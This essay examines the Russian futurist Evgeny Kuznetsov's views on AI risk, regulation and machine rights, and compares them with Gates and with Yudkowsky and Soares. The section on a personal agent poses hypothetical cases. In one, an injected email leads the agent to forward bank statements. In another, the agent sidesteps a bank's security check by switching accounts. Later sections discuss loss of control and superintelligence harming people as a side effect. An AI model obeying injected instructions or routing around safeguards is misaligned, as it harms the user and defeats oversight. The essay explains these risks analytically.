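# Evgeny Kuznetsov on AI risk and how humanity might survive the transition

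## Who is Evgeny Kuznetsov, and where has he spoken about AI?

Evgeny Kuznetsov is a Russian futurist and venture investor who spent about seven years as a manager at the Russian Venture Company (RVC), a state-backed firm set up to develop Russia's venture capital industry. He often talks to the Russian press about how technology is changing society. In the autumn of 2026 he discussed what people should fear in artificial intelligence, whether anyone can regulate it, and how people might one day have to treat it. His published biographies list no research post in AI. His background is in financing and promoting new technology, while most of the English-language arguments about AI risk came from laboratories and institutes.

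### From election campaigns to venture capital

The fullest account of Kuznetsov's life appears at the end of his *Отставание для нас — это скрепа* (roughly, "Lagging behind is what holds us together"), a long 2018 monologue on why Russia keeps falling behind in technology. He was born in St Petersburg on 6 August 1970 and graduated from the state university there. He went into political analysis, did sociological research, developed his own forecasting methods and ran campaigns in federal and regional elections. He worked at a strategy think tank in the north-west in 2001–2002, then moved to the public relations agency Imageland Edelman. In 2006 he and Simon Kordonsky set up a foundation to support science, education and medicine.

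Kuznetsov joined RVC in 2009, first running development and communications. In April 2014 he became deputy chief executive in charge of the project office, with a seat on the management board, and in December 2015 he took over programmes. He was acting chief executive in 2016, but his biographies differ on when he started. The 2018 biography lists him in the post from July to December, while one version of Startup Village's *Eugeny Kuznetsov*, a speaker page for a Russian startup conference, lists April as the start. He announced in March 2017 that he was leaving.

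Since then, his firm has been Digital Evolution Ventures. The 2025 version of Startup Village's *Eugeny Kuznetsov* lists him as its founder and chief executive. It also lists him as an ambassador for Singularity University, a Californian training company that the inventor Ray Kurzweil co-founded, a title he already held in 2018. *Киборги и робовладельцы*, his November 2026 interview with the magazine Vokrug Sveta ("Around the World"), introduces him as a member of the expert council of the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, which the Russian government founded to promote new projects. The agency is usually called ASI, but it has no connection with artificial superintelligence, which has the same abbreviation in English.

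One project from Kuznetsov's years at RVC, the National Technology Initiative, bears directly on his forecasting. The Russian president proposed the programme in December 2014, and the prime minister made RVC its project office in 2015, according to RUSSOFT's *RVC publishes its Annual Report 2015* (2016). Startup Village counts Kuznetsov among the people who started the programme. He explained the idea to the journalist Andrey Konstantinov in an interview that survives in English as *What will be the markets and technologies in 10 years* (2015). The state would identify markets that did not exist yet, find entrepreneurs who wanted to enter them, and remove obstacles for them, with the goal of Russian technological leadership by 2035. To agree on the markets, about six hundred people joined a "Foresight Fleet", a gathering on board ship where they debated until they shared a picture of the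 future and then voted. NeuroNet, the market for communication between people and machines, came first.

### What such a career teaches a person to notice

Some of what he tended to focus on in interviews from those years also comes up in what he said in 2026. His background doesn't establish whether he is right about AI, and it is poor evidence of his motives.

In 2015 Kuznetsov told Konstantinov that every good use of a drone would also bring some threat. His examples were a drone that turned up on the White House lawn, one that carried nuclear waste to the Japanese prime minister's roof, and one that photographs the neighbours naked. In each example, the threat comes from the person flying the drone. He complained that officials forbid everything just in case, which stops the market. He wanted rules and clear liability, and asked whether the owner, the developer, or whoever wrote the software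 should pay when a robotic car has an accident. In 2026 the news site Life.ru published his opinion of AI under the headline *Страшны люди, а не ИИ* ("It is people who are frightening, not AI").

Kuznetsov also pays attention to how established companies protect themselves from newcomers. In 2015 he said that old industries win the battle for government money because they have lobbyists, while new ones have entrepreneurs. By 2018 he was describing this from experience. He said that in 2011 the presidential administration sent the big state companies instructions meant to get them to set up venture funds, and nearly all of them replied that they saw no need. When new development institutions such as RVC followed, large companies recognised the threat to their business and raised barriers against newcomers, until entrepreneurs began to leave the country. He raised a similar concern about AI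 in September 2026, when, according to Life.ru, he warned that organisations formally responsible for AI safety could end up holding back small developers and protecting the market leaders.

Kuznetsov likes the story of how petrol cars beat electric and steam cars, which were better machines, because any American pharmacy sold petrol and hardly anyone had electricity. He said in 2018 that corporate venture funds lost all their money for the first ten years and began to change their parent companies only in the tenth or even the fifteenth year. Anyone who has watched that happen has decent grounds for expecting a new technology to spread slowly. But those grounds come from technologies that people had to buy, install and learn to manage. It isn't obvious that they apply to an AI that can do part of the installing itself, and experience in venture capital doesn't show whether they do.

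Kuznetsov focuses more on countries than many people who write about AI risk do. In his 2018 monologue, he described the world as a race between nations to find better ways of organising people, in which those who go first suffer for their mistakes and latecomers can catch up by mobilising. He listed problems of the digital economy that neither China nor the United States nor Europe had solved: machines pushing out workers, the collapse of online privacy, and democracy's vulnerability to manipulation through social networks. He also mentioned climate change. He did not mention AI escaping its developers' control, but the text is about Russia's backwardness, so he had no particular reason to. He did discuss the military danger of machines at length. He expected the world's armies to switch to fully robotic, autonomous weapons, and he thought Russia could build a prototype for the testing ground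 but could never build a million robots. This made him hopeful because, he said, military shocks had always helped to replace an idle Russian elite.

In 2015 Kuznetsov called machines' ability to understand meaning a giant market that could rebuild the world economy, and he expected robotic services to replace a huge number of traditional ones. This was an early and fairly good description of what language models have since started. But he made the remark in passing, in a list of promising businesses, and when Konstantinov asked what had struck him most on the ship, he talked about digital medicine.

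### The texts

What he has said about AI, and about the change it belongs to, comes mainly from one essay and two press pieces.

The essay is ten years old and fills pages 42 to 65 of *Вызов 2035* ("Challenge 2035"), a mixture of analytical articles and science fiction stories by Agamirzyan, Belousov and colleagues (2016). Kuznetsov wrote it as deputy chief executive of RVC, which initiated the book. It is the only one of these texts in which he sets out an argument at length without an interviewer steering him. It is about the redistribution of power between regions, companies and states up to about 2035. It discusses robots, virtual worlds and life extension, but not an AI with aims of its own. The essay is therefore good evidence of how he imagines the transition, meaning the period in which society rebuilds its economy and institutions around AI and related technologies, but weak evidence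 of his views on AI itself.

In the book's next chapter, right after Kuznetsov's, the consultant Andrei Zotov writes that the real problem is the vanishing difference between artificial and living minds, and that the gradual merging of the two rules out apocalyptic stories of a war between them. The passage is close enough to Kuznetsov's views that it could easily be mistaken for his.

On 17 September 2026, Life.ru published a short news story reporting Kuznetsov's comments on Radio Komsomolskaya Pravda about Bill Gates's proposal for an international organisation to control AI. The story quotes him directly only twice, once on why old kinds of regulation would be easy to evade and once on people being the frightening part. The other sentences are unattributed, including a warning that strict limits modelled on those for nuclear technology could slow promising work. They probably summarise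 what he said on air, since his second quotation continues from them with "that is", but Life.ru's editors chose the wording and emphasis. The site carries a notice that it operates with financial support from Russia's Ministry of Digital Development.

The best of the recent material is a question-and-answer interview in Vokrug Sveta, dated 28 November 2026. Kuznetsov's answers run to several paragraphs, and he discusses the future standing of AI systems as well as their present uses. As is usual in a magazine interview, the interviewer chose the topics, and Kuznetsov, speaking to a general audience, gives no references or probabilities. Several of his most interesting sentences begin with "if", and a summary that leaves out the "if" will turn a thought about the twenty-second century into a prediction.

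Two other pieces, the 2015 interview and the 2018 monologue, are useful background to his thinking, though neither is about AI risk. None of the texts date from between March 2018 and September 2026, when large language models arrived and the public argument about AI changed greatly. If he changed his mind in that time, we can't tell from these texts when or why.

Kuznetsov is one of the most common surnames in Russia, so it is also easy to credit him with other people's words. On 28 October 2026, the broadcaster RT quoted Sergey Kuznetsov, who heads the department of data analysis and artificial intelligence at HSE University's computer science faculty, in *Аналитик Кузнецов* (2026). Sergey Kuznetsov considers the threats from AI real and effective international control very hard to arrange. Evgeny Kuznetsov also has doubts about international control, which makes the two easier to confuse.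 The authorship and date of a book called *Russia and the World of Technological Dictate* remain unconfirmed, and none of the biographies mentions it, so it would be rash to rely on it.

### The terms of the debate

People who argue about AI risk lean on a handful of terms, and they do not always mean the same things by them.

The technological singularity is the point after which smarter-than-human AI makes change too fast and strange for past experience to guide us. The mathematician and writer Vernor Vinge described it in 1993. Vokrug Sveta opened its interview with Kuznetsov by putting to him Vinge's claim that, once an intelligence greater than ours appears, change comes like lightning, nobody can predict it, and all past experience becomes useless. Kuznetsov disputes both the claim about speed and the claim about history. The two are separate, since a slow change could still be unlike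 anything before it, and a very fast one could follow a pattern that historians know well.

Other Russian writers use "singularity" differently. Kostina (2020), in *Цифровое общество*, an article on digital society, traces the term to Vinge in 1983 and defines it as the moment when computers become more powerful than the human mind, which Kurzweil expects in 2045. This definition doesn't specify what happens to people. The foreword to *Вызов 2035* departs further from Vinge, presenting technological singularity and radical Islam as competing visions of the future. In Kuznetsov's own essay, "Singularity" is a scenario in which a few rich technology clusters pull away from the rest of the world, without a superhuman machine causing it. His meaning depends on the year, so anyone quoting him on "the singularity" has to check the date.

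A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, so a program that beats everyone only at chess or protein design does not qualify. The singularity is something that happens to a society, and it is at least conceivable that someone could build a superintelligence without a singularity following.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could happen even if everyone survives, for example under a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever remove. A terrible war from which people eventually recover would not count as an existential catastrophe.

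Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct important AI systems. It could happen quietly, without the revolt that films have taught people to expect. For example, a government would be close to losing control if it had handed so much of its work to AI systems that it no longer dared to switch them off.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI that works as they wish. Much of the disagreement about where the danger lies concerns these two. A model that faithfully follows its user will also help a fraudster unless its developers have trained it to refuse, so progress on obedience alone can leave misuse unchanged or make it easier. Policing fraudsters, meanwhile, does nothing about a system that pursues something nobody asked for. The dangers in the Life.ru item,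 cybercrime and the development of dangerous biological and chemical substances, are all forms of misuse. It is harder to tell how much loss of control worries Kuznetsov, because that depends on what he thinks a superintelligence would be.

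## Does he see superintelligence as a threat or as a successor?

In September 2026 Kuznetsov said on the radio that the frightening thing about AI is the people who use it. He was talking about tools that already exist. In November he told a magazine that, a century from now, keeping a thinking machine as property might look barbaric. That remark concerns a being that may never exist. He does not call superintelligence a threat to human survival or humanity's successor in either remark, though the second leaves room for something like a successor.

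### "People, not AI"

Life.ru shortened his words for its headline. In the full sentence, he is frightened by the "people who start using it for their own, not always good, purposes". According to the item, the main danger comes from how people apply AI, which already makes cybercrime easier and might help with dangerous biological or chemical substances.

This is a convincing account of who commits cybercrime. But these reasons support the claim that people are frightening much better than the claim that AI is harmless in itself. People who misuse AI can be frightening even if AI is also dangerous in itself. To rule that out, Kuznetsov would need to show that AI does no serious harm unless somebody wants the harm, and the item contains no argument for this.

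One of his own examples of useful AI suggests how it could harm people without anyone intending it. In *Expert* (2025), a short news item on www1.ru, he predicted that AI might become a mandatory assistant for Russian doctors making diagnoses. He said it beat traditional methods by 5–10 percentage points on lung scans and mammograms, and was more sensitive than the average specialist, meaning that it correctly identified a larger share of the people who had a disease. Suppose specialists find the tumours in 80 of every 100 patients who have them, and the system finds them in 85 to 90. That is an improvement, but 10 to 15 patients still go home with a wrong result. If doctors trust the assistant so much that they stop looking carefully themselves, they may also miss tumours they would once have caught.

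If "people" includes everyone who built, bought or trusted the system, the claim that people are at fault here too can hardly be false, and a regulator can't use it to decide whom to watch. On the same page, Life.ru's editors linked to their story about six unexpected cases of AI disobedience that OpenAI had disclosed. The link shows that the other kind of danger was already in the news, though it isn't evidence of what Kuznetsov thinks.

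### From tool to subject

The November argument is more careful. Vokrug Sveta asked him only about Vinge and the speed of change. After answering, he brought up the future standing of AI on his own, as a further storyline.

Kuznetsov argues that as long as AI remains a tool, the question is one of safety and control, not rights. If it gains memory, goals of its own, and the capacity to be aware of its situation and make decisions, people's attitude to it will change. By the twenty-second century, our wish to class a rational system as a thing forever may look as archaic as ancient societies in which some people counted as human and others as property. Society would then have to redraw the line between a tool, a subject (someone who acts and has a point of view) and a new kind of rational being.

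The comparison is plainly with slavery, although in that answer he speaks of property and doesn't use the word. The magazine's title does make the pun, with *робовладельцы* ("robot-owners"), which is one letter away from the Russian for "slave-owners". But editors usually write titles, so the pun adds nothing to what he said.

Intelligence isn't one of Kuznetsov's four conditions. He would presumably still call a superintelligence a tool if it had no goals beyond its immediate task, and a machine no cleverer than a ten-year-old could meet all four. The passage is about who deserves recognition, which hardly depends on how powerful the machine is, so it isn't a theory of superintelligence.

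It is also a forecast about attitudes. He says people will come to see such a system differently, which is weaker than saying it would have moral status, meaning that its interests would count for their own sake. People could be wrong either way, by granting rights to a program that merely talks movingly about itself or by continuing to deny them to one that suffers. Kuznetsov gives no test for telling the two apart, and Western writers on the subject struggle with the same problem.

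The slavery comparison only works once one has accepted his "if". Enslaved people were always people, though the societies that owned them refused to admit it. The comparison can't settle whether a machine is someone who can be wronged, because that is still in doubt. Kuznetsov objects to the wish to fix the machine's status *forever*, so someone could agree with him and still treat every present system as a tool, provided they were willing to reconsider later.

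The comparison also fits badly because software can be copied, while a freed slave is only one more person, with roughly the powers of any other. Kuznetsov pointed out in September that people can use a trained neural network almost anywhere that has the computing power. A society that recognised one such being might soon have a million of them, and he doesn't discuss how it would share out votes, property or jobs.

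He says its standing would change "not necessarily" because the AI rebels, and thinks it more likely that people themselves will grasp how much has changed. He doesn't rule out a revolt, but gives no estimate of how likely one is. He also isn't known to have given a probability that AI will cause human extinction. He may think the chance is negligible, but he may also think such numbers are worthless or never have been asked, so the lack of an estimate shouldn't be read as a low one.

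### A personal agent and the four conditions

A real product makes the conditions easier to judge. Fortune reported in December 2026, in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web on their own initiative, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. A woman might connect her mailbox and a payment card and ask such an agent to keep her elderly father supplied with groceries. It would place an order every week, find another shop when the first ran out of his usual bread, and write to complain when a delivery went missing.

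The agent clearly meets the condition about decisions, since it chose the second shop and paid without asking her. It could hardly do the job without a record of what the father eats and what it ordered last week, so it also has memory, at least in the sense of stored information. Kuznetsov doesn't say whether he means more than that by memory, such as a continuous recollection of its own past.

The agent probably fails the condition about goals. It sets itself small aims, such as finding bread, but they all serve an errand she gave it, and it should drop them when she cancels the errand. However, training can leave a system with tendencies that nobody asked for, and a few weeks of successful grocery orders wouldn't reveal them. Awareness of its situation is the hardest condition to judge. The agent may be able to use correct information about its position, such as that it is a program, which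 card it can charge, and that she can disconnect it. But using this information doesn't prove that the agent is aware of anything, and the way it shops wouldn't settle the question.

The agent meets at most two of the four conditions. By Kuznetsov's criteria it is therefore a tool, and the question is how to keep it safe and under control, which seems right.

The agent could still easily escape control in small ways. Suppose a fraudster sends the woman an email that instructs the agent to forward her bank statements. If the agent obeys, it is working for somebody else, and she can't correct it until she notices. "People, not AI" describes that case well. But the same thing can happen without a fraudster. Suppose she has told the agent never to let her father run out of food, and her bank's security check keeps blocking the payments, so the agent moves the orders to another connected account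 that has no such check. Nobody meant any harm, and the goal is still hers, but the agent has got around one of the things that could have stopped it.

Neither case is a full loss of control, because she can still disconnect the card, and not much depends on one man's groceries. The same behaviour would be far more serious in software that runs a bank's payments or an electricity grid. Such software could cause that trouble without any memory of its past or any idea of what it is. Switching off one copy may not be enough if people can run a trained network almost anywhere, which is why Kuznetsov thinks older kinds of regulation would be easy to evade.

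The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy goes much further. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that we could not control a general superintelligence, because we would need a safety system that never fails, however advanced the AI becomes and whoever hacks it. Such an AI would be far more advanced than a shopping agent, and a single failure isn't always fatal. But the AI he describes could escape control without being aware of anything, and the hackers he mentions are people.

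Kuznetsov's four conditions are a reasonable first attempt at saying when we might owe a machine something, but a poor guide to when it becomes dangerous. He ties the question of safety and control to the period when AI is a tool, and doesn't say what happens to that question afterwards. It surely wouldn't go away, since human beings have rights and every country still has police.

### The other successor: people with new abilities

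In the same interview Kuznetsov describes another possible successor to present-day humanity, one descended from us. The interviewer asked whether genetic engineering and brain–computer interfaces might change people so much that their minds would no longer be very human. Kuznetsov thinks a cyborg would certainly have different abilities, including a different memory, faster access to knowledge and a different attention span. He expects the basic motives to be much more stable, because humans are adaptive creatures trying to satisfy their needs. Once the basic needs are met, creativity, justice, recognition and meaning matter more. (This is close to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, though Kuznetsov doesn't mention him.) He therefore doesn't see a cyborg, or an "elf" who lives for 500 years, as a different being, because it would have the same motives as people today,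 along with greater abilities and greater responsibility.

He doesn't expect this soon. In TASS's *Direct AI-human integration unlikely before mid-century*, a news agency report dated 31 March and apparently from 2025, he called further integration of natural and cybernetic intelligence "absolutely inevitable", but said a deeper connection between brain and AI was impossible before 2050–60 and would first need another wave of innovation. He thought implants might help in critical medical cases within a decade, but doubted that most people would ever adopt Neuralink's chips or any other device surgically implanted in the skull.

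These statements are compatible because Kuznetsov requires so little for "integration". His example is that we can no longer exist without a smartphone and a computer. For the next few decades, then, his augmented human is mostly a person with better devices. He presented his model as more complex than Kurzweil's exponential one because it allows for social resistance and cycles of adaptation. Kurzweil expects humans to merge with AI in 2045, so their dates differ by only about 5 to 15 years.

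If the danger in AI is people with bad purposes, as Kuznetsov said in September, it grows when people's abilities multiply and their motives stay the same, even if unchanged motives reassure those who worry that our descendants will become strangers to us. A dictator who lives for 500 years may want just what dictators have always wanted, but his subjects can no longer wait for him to die. People have often killed for recognition, which Kuznetsov lists among the higher needs.

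### Does wider communication make people kinder?

Kuznetsov gives a reason to be less worried about this. He admits that nobody yet knows how people whose minds are directly connected to computers will treat one another, but he says we know for certain from history that wider communication makes society as a whole more humane. In early cultures, he says, "human" and "fellow tribesman" often meant the same thing, and people who spoke an incomprehensible language didn't count as human. Contact between peoples gradually led them to count more outsiders as human. The internet made other people's way of life constantly visible. AI can now translate context, cultural codes and lines of reasoning as well as words, so a cyborg's social circle could naturally extend well beyond one language or country.

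This idea has some merit. It is easier to despise people you have never heard explain themselves, and a good interpreter helps overcome that. Much the same widening would have to happen again for people to accept a machine as a subject, so the idea also gives some support to his forecast about AI.

"For certain" is far too strong, though, and Kuznetsov partly retracts it when he concedes that the internet did not abolish hatred. He claims only that it let people understand why others think and act differently. But people can understand others and still mistreat them. A swindler needs to know how the victim thinks, and an AI that can translate cultural codes would be very useful for the cybercrime Kuznetsov worries about. Shared language and customs don't offer much protection either. In Rwanda in 1994, the killers and their victims spoke the same language and often lived in the same villages,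 and broadcasters at the popular radio station RTLM urged the killers on.

The long-run pattern he describes may still be real. But contact between peoples grew along with trade, wealth, schooling and the rule of law, and he gives no reason for crediting communication in particular. He also says the boundary moved gradually, as peoples came into contact, yet he expects a new economic and political order to form around today's technologies in another 10 to 15 years.

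## What does he think humanity must do to get through the transition?

Kuznetsov has made many forecasts about the transition, some of them grim, but has given little advice on how to get through it. In his 2016 essay he wrote that a global economy and society need to transform their institutions of government as soon as possible. Ten years later he said on the radio that we would probably have to invent entirely new programmes for regulating AI. Life.ru adds that international controls should guard against the lobbying he had warned about.

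### Another 10 to 15 years

When Vokrug Sveta asked him about Vinge's claim, Kuznetsov said he was sceptical about lightning change. A technological break can be quick, he said, but society rebuilds itself more slowly. He thinks a new global political and economic model is already forming and will take another 10 to 15 years to become a settled way of producing things and running society. Counting from November 2026, that means between 2036 and 2041.

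He says new basic technologies in food, manufacturing, transport, communications and energy break up the old order by creating new industries, new owners of infrastructure and new ways for people to coordinate. Society then spends a long time building new institutions around the technology. He says this happened with the wheel, farming and the internet, so the coming changes will be abrupt but follow a familiar pattern.

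His examples support the order of events much better than the number of years. Farming took thousands of years to spread across Europe, while the web went from a physics laboratory to most homes in rich countries in about twenty years. He doesn't explain how he arrived at 10 to 15 years.

In *My open letter to Congress about AI* (December 2026), Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates rejects this kind of comparison. He calls the analogy with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading" because, he says, AI is the first technology that can think like a human. If he is right, AI may spread faster than Kuznetsov's examples suggest. But parliaments wouldn't act any faster, and Gates expects the institutions he wants to take years to build.

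The estimate is also less comforting than it sounds, because if technology breaks the old arrangements first and institutions follow slowly, there must be a period when the old rules have stopped working and nobody has written new ones. Suppose AI replaces a tenth of a country's office workers in three years, but the country takes twelve years to agree on new taxes and unemployment insurance. Those workers would spend nine years relying on a system designed for a different economy. Kuznetsov's reply to Vinge contains no advice for workers in that position.

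### The four belts of the 2016 essay

The essay forecasts in much more detail how the old order might break up. Kuznetsov thought the world would change from a hierarchy of countries into a set of belts that cut across them.

The "silicon valleys" at the top are clusters of technology companies with 100 to 200 million inhabitants, their own security systems and prices that keep everyone else out. A green belt of 1 billion people surrounds them. These people live comfortably by serving the valleys and take their culture from them. His existing example was Israel's relationship with Silicon Valley in California. A yellow belt of 4 to 5 billion people supplies labour, materials and components, and national governments keep it stable. The other 1 to 2 billion people live in a red belt of "managed instability", where traditional governments fall and the belts above take the talent and raw materials.

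These figures imply that the valleys hold about 1 to 3 per cent of humanity. They are rough, since a diagram in the same essay appears to put half a billion people there.

National governments are weakening because the largest companies have outgrown many national economies. A government that tries to keep every stage of production at home drives away businesses and talented people. Governments of rich countries see this, so they choose a promising region, such as Seoul, Shanghai or the area around London, Oxford and Cambridge, to compete to become a global hub. The region may flourish, but the government loses control over flows of goods, talent and resources.

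Kuznetsov expected resistance in every belt. Governments in the green belt would not want to lose their profitable valleys, governments in the yellow belt would not want outsiders running their best regions, and countries in the red belt would refuse to let others take them apart. "In the peak case", he wrote, these conflicts could lead to war in 2025–2035. That was his extreme case, but he thought some kind of worldwide conflict was likely, and the most probable of his scenarios includes what he called a "world hybrid war".

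### Three scenarios, and Russia's place in them

He then set out three scenarios and gave each a rough probability in words.

In "Singularity", which he rated as medium, technology advances so fast that national elites stop resisting and try to buy themselves a place in the valleys. People there achieve technical immortality and telepathy, and eventually merge into beings with many personalities. Everyone else knows about this only in a crude form, and a new religion grows up around it. The red zones suffer bombing and biological attacks that nobody can prove, such as a "sudden flu virus". Kuznetsov compared this world to Laputa, the flying island in *Gulliver's Travels*. He rated it no higher because readiness to build global governance lagged "dramatically" behind the technology.

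He gave the highest odds to the "Inquisition" scenario, in which the old leaders, such as the United States and Britain, come into conflict with China, India, Russia and Brazil. They compete in the red belt rather than fight each other directly. Sanctions and import substitution split world trade into blocs, and the rivals drop ethical limits on technology. After 15 to 20 years of hybrid war, epidemics and man-made disasters, they agree on a treaty to keep countries technologically equal. A commission called KOMKON gets a veto over research. Kuznetsov took the name from the Strugatsky brothers' science fiction, where a body called KOMKON can shut down whole fields of science.

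In "Fall of Rome", which he thought unlikely, the conflict becomes uncontrollable. Fundamentalists take over several states and obtain advanced weapons, and after ten years of war the United States gives way. Companies retreat into fortified cities. Progress becomes 10 to 100 times slower, and recovery takes centuries.

Each scenario includes a "strategy for Russia", which is the closest the essay comes to practical advice. He thought Russia stood on the border between the yellow and red belts. Under "Singularity", it should fight to turn one or two areas, such as Moscow–St Petersburg and Tomsk–Novosibirsk, into global hubs. Success would give a tenth to a sixth of Russians the living standards of the valleys, a third those of the green belt, and about half those of the yellow belt. Under "Inquisition", Russia becomes the "spearhead" of a China-led bloc, specialising in war, unconventional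 weapons and copying foreign technology. He also calls Russia a "mercenary" in that scenario, so this reads more like a prediction than a goal. Under "Fall of Rome", Russia, perhaps having lost some of its territory, survives by trading in arms and technology and depends on the corporate cities for medicine and consumer goods.

None of this explains how humanity could reach a good outcome, and the essay doesn't describe one. Zotov's chapter, "Surviving in the New Technological World", is less helpful than its title suggests. It mainly borrows Kuznetsov's belts and advises Russia to develop technology instead of living off raw materials.

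### How the forecast has aged

"Inquisition" has held up best. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought far heavier sanctions and pushed Russia closer to China. State capitalism has also appeared in the US, a country he counted as liberal, whose government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. But sanctions and import substitution had begun in 2014, so on these points he was extending a trend he could already see. He was wrong about how Russia would fight, expecting it to compete through the poorest regions, but it sent its own army into a large neighbouring country.

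There is still no treaty and no commission with a veto. If we count his 15 to 20 years of confrontation from 2014, pressure for one should come between 2029 and 2034. Humans have not become immortal or telepathic, and Islamic State, his model for the fundamentalists of "Fall of Rome", lost its last territory in Syria in 2019.

He was most clearly wrong about national governments losing control of the flow of valuable goods. No technology cluster has broken away from its country, and the US government now decides which foreign companies may use the best AI chips. The essay also doesn't mention AI systems that write software or do research, which have changed the technology industry more than anything he listed.

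### Gates's proposal and Kuznetsov's objection

On 26 August 2026, in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates called for new national and international institutions to manage AI. He wants an international one because countries with good institutions of their own "will still be exposed to risks that cross borders", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*.

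According to Life.ru, Kuznetsov objects that such a body is unlikely to work if it copies existing models of regulation, since people can run a trained network almost anywhere with the necessary computing power. "The old ones simply won't work," he said of existing programmes, because they are very easy to evade.

Kuznetsov and Gates disagree less than this suggests. Gates's essay, as quoted in *Notes on Bill Gates' AI manifesto* (Alexander, 2026), describes a body "unlike any other institution we have ever created". He says it would need elements of nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer, "and more". The Russian business site rb.ru shortened this to a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. If Kuznetsov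 was responding to a version like that, he was criticising a simpler proposal than Gates's.

His doubt is also fairly common. The leaders of OpenAI proposed an "IAEA" for superintelligence in 2023, but less than a year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that the search for a single institutional solution had faded. Bill Gates warned in September that agreement could be harder to reach than the Cold War limits on nuclear weapons, according to Apa.az's *Bill Gates says global AI framework 'more difficult' to create* (2026).

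Kuznetsov's alternative is the "completely new programmes". He may have described one on air, but Life.ru's short item doesn't cover what it would contain, who would run it or how it would stop people slipping away. In *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint of his text, Gates does name a starting point, asking the countries that host the leading developers and control critical parts of the supply chain to begin meeting now.

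### Where can anyone control AI?

Kuznetsov's objection concerns a network that is already trained. A company must first obtain chips and train the network. Afterwards it may publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and then people use it. Control is much easier at some of these stages than at others.

Chips are physical goods, and few companies can make the best ones. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using such centres abroad to run Nvidia's chips without importing them. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), The Business Times cites unnamed sources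 who say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

That would be a real effect, but only a delay. Washington wrote the rule because companies had found a way round the earlier restrictions, which also supports Kuznetsov. The rule is only weeks old, and companies may find a way round it too.

Training the most capable models takes thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, so an inspector could find the site. Knowing what to demand there is harder. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model therefore fails about twice as often, and any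 copy of it has the same limit. But the previous model scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up roughly a sixth of the improvement.

A likely reason, which Gates gives in the reprint, is that a model that can find a flaw for a company to fix can also help a criminal exploit it. If so, a model that is good at programming will be fairly good at hacking, no matter what its developer leaves out of the training data. Someone with the weights and some computing power could also train the model on the missing material.

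Releasing a model's weights is the last decision by a single identifiable company that a government could block. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and nobody can now recall every copy. A government could require tests before such a release. American policy is weaker. GeekWire reports that under an executive order of June 2026, the government asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, and the order forbids turning this into a licensing requirement. Gates told GeekWire that the scheme seemed "so empty" because he couldn't see what result would trigger action or what the action would be.

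Kuznetsov is right about published weights once people are using the model, though his phrase about the necessary computing power matters. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each, before counting working memory. That is too much for a phone or a home computer, but a criminal group could rent the chips, and no inspector could track every set of thirteen chips in the world.

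His objection is weaker for models that a company runs on its own computers. The company can see what customers ask for and cut them off, and a government can order it to do so. Gates wants compulsory monitoring of every model able to design new molecules, including free ones, with rules that stop a company from copying the model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. This is feasible while the developer runs the model, but it is hard to see how it would work on someone else's computer, and Gates admits he hasn't seen a specific proposal.

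An international body would therefore have to work mostly before release, when it could deal with a few large companies instead of millions of users. Kuznetsov's warning about market leaders applies here. If compulsory tests cost $5 million per model, a company with billions in revenue could easily pay, while a firm of twenty people might have to close. Regulators could spare most small developers by exempting models trained with little computing power, but the leaders would still lobby over the limit. The American chip rule raises a similar problem between countries because it slows down a competitor of the American laboratories, whatever its effect on security.

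## How does his view compare with Western AI safety arguments?

Kuznetsov doubts regulation because people would evade it or bend it to their own advantage. Several Western researchers fear a catastrophe that could happen even if nobody did this. He isn't known to have answered any of these researchers by name. The Western figures he has discussed are Vinge, Kurzweil and Gates, so the comparison with the others is not his own, and he might not accept all of it.

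### A catastrophe without a villain

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and Nate Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) starts from how developers make AI systems. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, so the resulting drives may differ from the ones they intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who use contraception.

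The next step in the argument is that a superintelligence could probably achieve more of any goal by using land, energy and materials that people need, even if it didn't hate anyone. According to ForkLog's *AI Expert Warns of Superintelligent AI Threats*, a report on a podcast interview, Yudkowsky thinks that something very powerful and indifferent to people will generally destroy them, deliberately or as a side effect. It might kill them to stop them building a rival system, or it might keep building power stations and data centres until the Earth could no longer radiate the heat away. He adds that developers would have to get its aims right on the first try, because a failure would kill everyone.

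Kuznetsov's view that the danger is "people, not AI" doesn't address this argument. He fears people with bad purposes, but the developers Yudkowsky and Soares describe may have good ones. Nothing he said on the radio gives a reason to expect a good outcome even if an honest laboratory builds a superintelligence to cure cancer and no criminal ever gets near it. He has also said that a future AI need not rebel, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a rebellion either. They expect AI to harm people as a side effect of pursuing its goals, much as a company that drains a marsh harms the frogs.

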